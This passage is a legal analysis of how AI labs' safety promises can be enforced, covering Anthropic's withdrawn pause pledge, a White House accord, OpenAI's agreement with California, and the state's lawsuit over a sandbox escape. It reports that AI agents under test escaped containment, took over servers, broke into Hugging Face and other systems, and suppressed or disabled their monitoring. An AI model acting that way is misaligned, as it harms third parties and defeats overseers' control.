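The freeze that the four groups want from a court resembles one Anthropic once promised voluntarily. From 2023, the company said it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026, and nobody has a clear legal claim against it for doing so. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 isn't legally binding either. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general appears to be binding, but it mostly covers who at OpenAI makes safety decisions and places few requirements on what they decide.

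### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It set up AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Because the pledge covered training, it applied to research inside the lab as well as to products.

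Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems".

Anthropic can still pause, but on narrower terms. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, reports that a pause now requires Anthropic's leaders to decide that two conditions are both met. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies largely on publication, with a Frontier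 Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and rules for outside review. Anthropic kept those sections in version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, as quoted by Mentat, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". This is a reasonable point about collective action, since a lab that stops alone gives up its influence while the dangerous research continues elsewhere. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause means little unless it holds when pausing would put the lab at a disadvantage. Still, the old pledge was never quite unconditional, because earlier versions let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold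 without comparable protections.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Participants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. One conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that in more than a dozen conversations and had invited the critic to hold the company to it.

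Those conversations could support a legal claim more easily than the published policy could. Courts enforce contracts, which require an exchange, and the public gave Anthropic nothing in return for its pledge. The main exception in American law is promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. If an engineer turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic personally assured her that it would pause, she could try such a claim. Anthropic would answer that it had revised the policy several times before, so she should have expected further changes. Even if she won, a court would be far more likely to award her the lost salary than to order a pause.

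### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with six technology executives. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from the principle of self-responsibility: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

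- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

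The accord covers automated research better than the 2023 White House commitments did, since most of those concerned products. Its internal controls are supposed to prevent incidents such as a model escaping from a training run and entering another company's servers. The terms are otherwise loose. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. None of the four layers has a deadline, a penalty or a duty to publish the auditor's findings.

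*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and ABP Live quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An executive order issued the same day did not codify them. According to Kumari, the order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days.

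A court is unlikely to treat the accord as a contract, because the government gave the companies nothing in return for their promises. The text could still matter in a lawsuit. The signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law required it, so if one never hired an auditor, a regulator could argue that it had misled the public.

The clearest follow-up so far came from OpenAI, which named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the accord. Apollo will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment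 and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish what it finds.

Critics object to how much control OpenAI keeps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones has an interest, since its parent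 organisation has sued OpenAI, but the companies' own announcements describe the restrictions. Some of the restrictions are also defensible, because an assessor with unrestricted access to unreleased models is a security risk. OpenAI's protocols also provide for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

The restrictions are harder to reconcile with Sam Altman's promise on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's pledge, and worries that OpenAI mentioned only the accord because it is retreating to the weaker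 promise. He is still glad that the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them. The accord requires only an "independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company can comply with very little, whereas a pledge of employee-level access is specific enough for outsiders to check.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2025 it wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so those of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan. California agreed not to object, subject to conditions, in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. California Attorney General Rob Bonta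 said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

The main safety terms are these:

- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
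- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give it an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions.
- The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to this power.
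- The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC, but can attend its board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
- OpenAI must continue to take measures against risks "to teens and others" from developing and deploying AI.
- The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

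A document called a memorandum may or may not be binding. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is expressly "voluntary, not legally binding". The Californian memorandum has terms that would make little sense in a non-binding document. The signatories confirm that they can bind their organisations, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. California also gave up something valuable when it agreed not to object. A court would very probably treat the memorandum as a contract, although it calls many of its terms "representations", which gives OpenAI some room to argue about what it promised for the future.

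Only California and OpenAI can sue under the agreement, because its terms apply only to them. Hugging Face could argue that the state made the agreement to protect parties like it, but California courts are wary of such claims. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies that had accepted federal money failed to create the jobs they had promised for unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The state's supreme court ruled that the residents could not sue, because they benefited only incidentally from a contract with the government. Delaware secured its own conditions, which its attorney general would enforce. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists them, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

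The agreement has limited reach over day-to-day research. The duty to consider nothing but the mission binds the PBC's board and the committee's members. The agreement reaches the decisions of OpenAI staff, including the responders who advised in June that the test could continue, only through the committee's oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, is therefore only partly right to argue that the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, such as how to supervise the agents and when to resume testing, were precisely the kind the attorneys general had in mind. The agreement also sets no standard for a sandbox. California could ask whether the committee had supervised OpenAI's testing at all, but a committee that reviewed a bad plan in good faith might well have complied.

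There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that OpenAI hadn't resisted. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on what the company tells them.

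The boards also overlap. Both attorneys general required that, by the end of the first year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card*. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. When the parties signed, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) raised the question of the nonprofit's independence, and OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's request for details of the safeguards. Even so, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, largely because of the rule on safety decisions.

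Nobody is known to have gone to court to enforce the agreement. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it cited the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute on the first page of its complaint. The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. That might also breach OpenAI's promise in the agreement to give the office timely information about its operations. The state probably prefers the statutes because they allow civil penalties and an order to end a public danger. The agreement sets no penalty, though a judge could order OpenAI to perform it, for instance by handing over the information.

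### Other ways to enforce a promise

The table sets out the main routes under American law, starting with contract.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or settlement | The parties, and occasionally an intended beneficiary | An exchange of promises and a breach |
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading statement that would matter to consumers, or an unfair practice |
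| Securities law | Investors who bought or sold the securities, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that would matter to an investor, and often intent or recklessness |
| Duties of a PBC's directors | Shareholders above a minimum holding | A failure to weigh the public purpose, or a breach of the charter |

None of these routes lets a bystander such as Hugging Face sue a lab over its safety policy, though the bystander could still use the policy as evidence in a negligence case.

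### Deception law and the FTC's inquiry

Section 5 bars "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. For more than 20 years it has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies, most of which no law required.

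A safety framework could be the basis of a similar case, but much would depend on its wording. OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework that it will review the document at least once a year and potentially update it. Not For Private Gain points out that by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI still kept its promise if it reviewed the document and changed nothing, because it promised a review and only a possible update.

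The FTC would also have to show that the statement affected consumers' choices. A promise not to sell people's data matters to almost anyone who hands over data. But a ChatGPT subscriber may never have wondered how OpenAI isolates its test agents, and might have subscribed whatever the company said about it. The FTC would have a better case if the company had advertised its safety to business customers, who do ask about it.

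A company can usually withdraw a promise lawfully if it announces the change and applies it only to the future. The FTC made this distinction in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected, which the FTC alleged was unfair. Anthropic announced version 3.0 publicly, and its users had not handed over anything comparable that the old pledge protected. A deception case would be much stronger if Anthropic had trained a model in breach of the pledge while still advertising it, but the main complaint is that it withdrew the pledge.

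An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the agency served both companies with civil investigative demands for documents on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Such a demand works much like a subpoena and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation. The FTC is not known to have charged either company over the incidents.

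Any first penalty from the FTC might be small. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court closed its main route to recovering money for consumers directly in court. Settlements give the agency more power. A company that settles typically accepts an order to keep its promises for 20 years, and each later violation can bring a fine of more than $50,000. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. An order that required a lab to follow its own containment policy would therefore expose the lab to large fines for breaking a promise that had been voluntary.

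### Statements to investors

Investors have stronger rights than the public, because they can sue without waiting for a regulator. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which also covers private share sales, investors must show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that they relied on the statement.

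A safety policy is often too vague for either kind of claim. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after violating the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because HP had publicly praised its ethical standards. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim in 2017. It considered such a code "inherently aspirational", since publishing one doesn't amount to claiming that everybody obeys it. Investors have a better chance when a company has made concrete statements about safety. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, investors alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

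The HP decision would help an AI lab that told investors it takes safety seriously. If the lab told them that a monitor checks every action its agents take, and the monitor had been off during its riskiest tests, the case would look more like Massey's. Forecasts, such as those behind Anthropic's November declaration of dramatic acceleration, fall somewhere in between. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court decision on opinions in registration statements, that declaration would not be misleading just because it turned out to be wrong, but it could be if the company didn't believe it or left out facts that undermined its basis.

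Securities law also encourages companies to describe dangers they would rather not discuss. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 30 September that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The article's summary doesn't name the document containing the warning. A company preparing a stock-market listing would normally put such a warning among the risk factors in its prospectus, but it is only an inference that this one appeared there.

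Such a warning mainly protects the company, because investors can't easily complain about a risk they knew of when they bought. It doesn't limit what the company owes the victims of its agents. The Ninth Circuit has also ruled, in cases against Google's parent company and Facebook, that describing a risk as something that might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. A lab whose agents have broken into other companies' systems therefore can't safely tell investors only that this could happen.

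### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must run it for its shareholders' benefit, but a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of those materially affected by its conduct. Those affected surely include a company whose servers the lab's AI agents break into.

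They can't sue, though. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit or in how the company behaves. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can enforce the balancing duty. When CalMatters reported on OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion, so a 2% stake would have been worth around $10 billion. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A listing would therefore greatly increase the number of people who could bring such a case.

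They would still probably lose. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Anthropic's directors could defend the withdrawal of the pause pledge with the company's argument that a lab which stops alone leaves AI development to less careful rivals. That argument is hard to call irrational, even for someone who disagrees with it. Shareholders who want faster growth also have little reason to sue over a decision not to pause.

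OpenAI's directors have less freedom on safety, because the agreement with California requires a charter provision that bars them from weighing shareholders' profits in safety decisions. A board that hurried a dangerous test to meet a sales target would violate it, but it is hard to find someone who would sue. The nonprofit, a major shareholder, has the strongest claim to enforce its own mission, but most of its directors would be suing themselves. Other investors would be suing against their own financial interest. The attorneys general are better placed to sue, but even they would need internal documents to prove what the directors had considered.

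### Whether liability makes labs promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less, or more vaguely. A good example is the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's frontier AI law and with European rules. The California law allows penalties if OpenAI fails to follow the framework. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found it narrower and weaker. The new framework lacks the older one's commitment to stop further development once a model reaches critical capabilities. It is largely about models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the older one covers models that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI had also committed to working with outside evaluators, but now says that it "may solicit and obtain input".

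So the objection is right about how companies behave, but it is less clear that the public loses much. Dividing its promises between two documents protects OpenAI from some penalties. But the company did not withdraw the broader document, the Preparedness Framework, and a regulator could still bring a deception claim over a false statement in it.

Companies can also weaken promises that nobody can enforce. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, citing competition, even though it faced no realistic lawsuit over it. If the company was never going to stop while its rivals carried on, the old wording gave outsiders false comfort and the new wording is more accurate. Legislators and investors can then respond to the lack of a firm commitment to pause, which they have less reason to do while they believe a lab has promised to stop itself.

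Deception law also deters ambitious promises less than it may seem to. A lab risks little by saying it hopes to build a perfect sandbox, but it gets into trouble if it falsely claims to have one already. It can avoid liability with the least loss to itself by describing its present practice accurately. If it becomes vague instead, it loses whatever benefit the promise brought it with customers, staff and regulators, but only if they notice the change, which many of them won't.

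The objection is strongest when a lab drafts its promise alone and can choose terms that are easy to meet. OpenAI was less free to do this in its agreement with California because it needed the attorney general's signature.

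## California and Florida sue OpenAI over how it develops models

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, nearly 13 months after the state agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the controlling nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business; and up to 100 other parties whom the state may identify later. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, no state had previously sued specifically over the cyberattacks.

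Bonta can sue more easily than the advocacy groups because he doesn't have to show a loss of his own, and he can ask for civil penalties. He still has to prove what OpenAI said and did, and which law it broke.

### The assurances and the testing

California's case rests on the difference between how OpenAI described its testing and how it allegedly tested. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models closely and constantly, and tested them under strict control in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. At the same time, the state alleges, OpenAI stripped its experimental models of the protections it builds into its public ones, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

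OpenAI has already admitted some of this. It disclosed that it had run the July test with weaker safeguards than its commercial products, and that agents had earlier taken over one of its own servers. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* adds that after the attack the company admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two later publications that the state also cites. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

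The state's other claims are allegations. Bonta says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI would have known about any signs it ignored, but it may only have been careless if it missed them. The state can leave this open for now because it makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning without first-hand knowledge. It also blames an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and NPR reports that it accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up. These claims will be hard to prove without internal messages and witnesses.

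OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the big labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

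If agents also escaped from labs with quite different management, OpenAI's priorities are a less convincing explanation for its own escapes, which weakens the argument about culture. Escapes at other labs aren't a defence in themselves, though, because a company can be liable even when others have done the same thing.

### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The admission so far appears only in the state's account, and Pusateri's published statements neither confirm nor deny the number. If OpenAI did say this to investigators, the state can use it in court, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statements when they are used against it.

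It is much less clear what the number counts. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred the difference when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint went further, describing "at least 80 reported cyber incidents". An agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that seized a stranger's server might each count as one loss of control. The total number of tests matters too, because 80 escapes in a thousand test runs would suggest much weaker containment than 80 in a million.

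The state alleges that only 27 of the incidents were public, which would leave at least 53 undisclosed. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents that promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (quoted by Mint). OpenAI might still have been reviewing old records, or might have thought some cases too trivial to mention, though the second explanation is hard to reconcile with that promise. If it had decided to withhold serious cases, the framework could become another misleading assurance.

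### The dispute over subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation and served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. International Business Times UK dates the subpoena to October. Both could be right, since the complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural.

OpenAI handed over a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders, which the state says described selected incidents only in general terms. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI hadn't answered the state's detailed questions. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. When the subpoena arrived, Pusateri said OpenAI would provide information about the incident and the company's response. He now says OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office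 and will continue to.

These accounts may describe the same exchange. OpenAI offered information about one incident and what it had done since, while the state wanted to know about every incident. The company has good reasons to withhold some details, because describing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers and its discussions with its lawyers are confidential. It is less clear why OpenAI couldn't provide a dated list of incidents with the dangerous details removed.

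The state could ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but a lawsuit also lets its lawyers question OpenAI's staff under oath during discovery, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses to cooperate. NPR observes that the state has so far drawn its allegations from reports that include OpenAI's own disclosures. Using those disclosures against OpenAI gives other labs a reason to publish less about their own escapes, unless regulators also pursue the labs that stay silent.

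### Whether the statements were misleading

The first of the two claims uses the Unfair Competition Law, under which a "fraudulent" practice is easier to prove than ordinary fraud. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer believed the statements and lost money.

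OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment protects posts about its research as part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had responded to reports of sweatshop conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters, and an activist sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that Nike's statements were false. The court ruled that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether Nike had told the truth.

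By the same reasoning, OpenAI's description of its own sandboxes could be commercial speech, especially in material for business customers. A forecast about AI risk or a scientific paper would be easier to defend.

Much will depend on the exact words, since a judge might treat "robust" monitoring as ordinary boasting because it is so vague, while anyone with the logs can check a claim of "constant" oversight. The state will also have to match each statement to the tests it described. If OpenAI said it monitored ChatGPT but failed to monitor a research model, the statement was misleading only if a reasonable reader would have taken it to cover both.

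The state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation, including software repositories, websites and government databases. Where this claim relies on California's hacking statute, Bonta faces the same difficulty as LASST over what OpenAI's staff knew, and he can avoid it the same way, by arguing that the testing was unfair.

The state's complaint dates the access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June 2026, according to International Business Times UK. If this was the Medicare breach, it happened before the attack on Hugging Face, which helps to settle a conflict between earlier reports.

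### Unsafe testing as a public nuisance

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is itself a public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons". Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, which usually means weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity.

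The best precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had advertised lead paint for use inside homes in the first half of the 20th century. An appeals court upheld the finding that three of them had created a public nuisance, though only in homes built before 1951. The companies had long since lost control of the paint. The court still held them responsible because they had promoted a use they actually knew was dangerous; carelessness alone would not have been enough.

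Bonta therefore needs to show what OpenAI knew, but it should be enough that the company knew of the hazard, even if nobody there knew that agents were inside Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he can use those warnings to show that it understood the danger. OpenAI would answer that it built a sandbox because it understood the danger, whereas the paint companies encouraged people to bring the hazard into their homes. This distinction is fair for the first tests but less persuasive for the run that OpenAI restarted on 7 July, after its agents had taken over an internal server.

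OpenAI will probably rely on *State v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), although a Californian judge wouldn't have to follow an Oklahoma decision. A trial judge had ordered the company to pay $465 million to deal with the addiction crisis, in a case about how it marketed opioid painkillers. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to one. It found that selling a lawful product rarely violates a right shared by the public, that Johnson & Johnson couldn't control the drugs after selling them, and that the company might otherwise be liable forever. It also thought lawmakers should deal with such a large social problem.

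Most of this reasoning doesn't fit an internal test well, because nobody bought the research model. OpenAI owned the computers it ran on, chose the task and could stop the run, so it is more like a factory whose chemicals leak into a river than a drug company. Bonta's case is even stronger on control than the lead paint case, in which the paint had been on other people's walls for more than 60 years.

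The requirement of a public right is a bigger problem for Bonta. Hugging Face is one company with claims of its own, and the law has other remedies for private wrongs. He can point to the people who rely on Hugging Face's platform and to the other systems that OpenAI's agents entered. He also argues that practically anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time, and NPR reports that the lawsuit mentions power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. But most of the public has so far faced a risk without suffering a loss, and the known incidents did far less damage than attacks on those targets would. A judge could find that the pattern of break-ins is a nuisance without accepting the state's worst forecasts.

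California courts have also rejected nuisance claims that depended on too long a chain of causes. In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), an appeals court ruled against cities and counties that couldn't connect gun companies' sales practices to criminals acquiring guns. In 2021, an Orange County judge rejected a case against opioid manufacturers because the local governments hadn't shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. In both cases, other people's decisions came between the company and the harm, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents went directly from its test to Hugging Face's servers.

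OpenAI's most natural defence is that its tests are useful. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of "unsafe testing", in International Business Times UK's paraphrase. Since OpenAI could have run the same test in a stronger sandbox, the state probably wins that argument, unless doing so would have been very expensive or made the results much less informative.

OpenAI can also argue that the nuisance is over, which would leave a court no reason to order the company to end it. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI is moving agents to "more isolated" test environments and spending significantly more on stepping in quickly when a model misbehaves. Bonta's answer is the company's own October report about agents that could switch off their monitoring. His case for an order would be much weaker if OpenAI could show several months of testing without another escape.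 The penalties for past violations would remain either way.

### How courts might count the violations

California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total is $400,000. Florida's lawyers put OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion, so a penalty of that size would not matter to the company.

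The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so judges choose a way of counting that suits the misconduct. When Overstock, an online retailer, advertised misleading price comparisons, the courts counted violations by the day and penalised it $6.8 million (*People v. Overstock.com*, 2017). In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for playing down the risks of pelvic mesh implants, counting the brochures and other communications that reached doctors and patients.

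The table applies several units to OpenAI, always assuming two defendants and the full $2,500. The last two figures are upper limits for hypothetical cases, one in which a misleading page stayed online for a year and one in which it reached a million Californian customers.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that was already public | 27 | $135,000 |
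| A Hugging Face server on which agents ran code | 41 | $205,000 |
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A day with a misleading page online | 365 | $1.8 million |
| A customer who saw the misleading page | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Counting agents seems artificial. If the law treats them as tools, using many of them is like trying 700 keys in one burglary, which is still one burglary. Counting losses of control is also difficult, because an agent that left its sandbox without touching anything that belonged to others may not have broken any law. Only counting customers produces a sum large enough to hurt OpenAI, and that count depends on the misleading statements. This may be one reason the state devotes so much space to those statements in a case about break-ins.

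A $5 billion penalty is still unlikely. The $2,500 is a maximum, and a judge has to consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and how wealthy the defendant is. The constitution also forbids excessive fines. In the pelvic mesh case, the judge used $1,250. At $10 a customer, the total in the last row of the table would be $20 million. If the court found that only the PBC had made the statements, every total in the table would fall by half.

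### Orders to change the research and give up profits

An injunction could affect OpenAI far more than the penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order California is seeking would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A court would then control some of the conditions under which a lab does its research, even if the research never leads to a product.

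Bonta was less specific in September 2025, when he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to OpenAI that neither it nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety in developing and deploying AI products. The letter followed reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT. "We leave it to them for the how," Bonta said at the time, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

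A judge can't leave OpenAI to decide what is secure in the same way, because an injunction must make clear what would put the company in contempt of court. An order to test "securely" would only restart the argument about what is secure. An order to run hacking tests on physically isolated machines, keep someone on duty who can stop a run, and report every escape to the state within three days would be much easier to enforce. The court could also appoint an outside monitor to assess sandboxes for the judge. Because the Foundation is also a defendant, an order could bind the nonprofit's board as well as the staff who run the tests.

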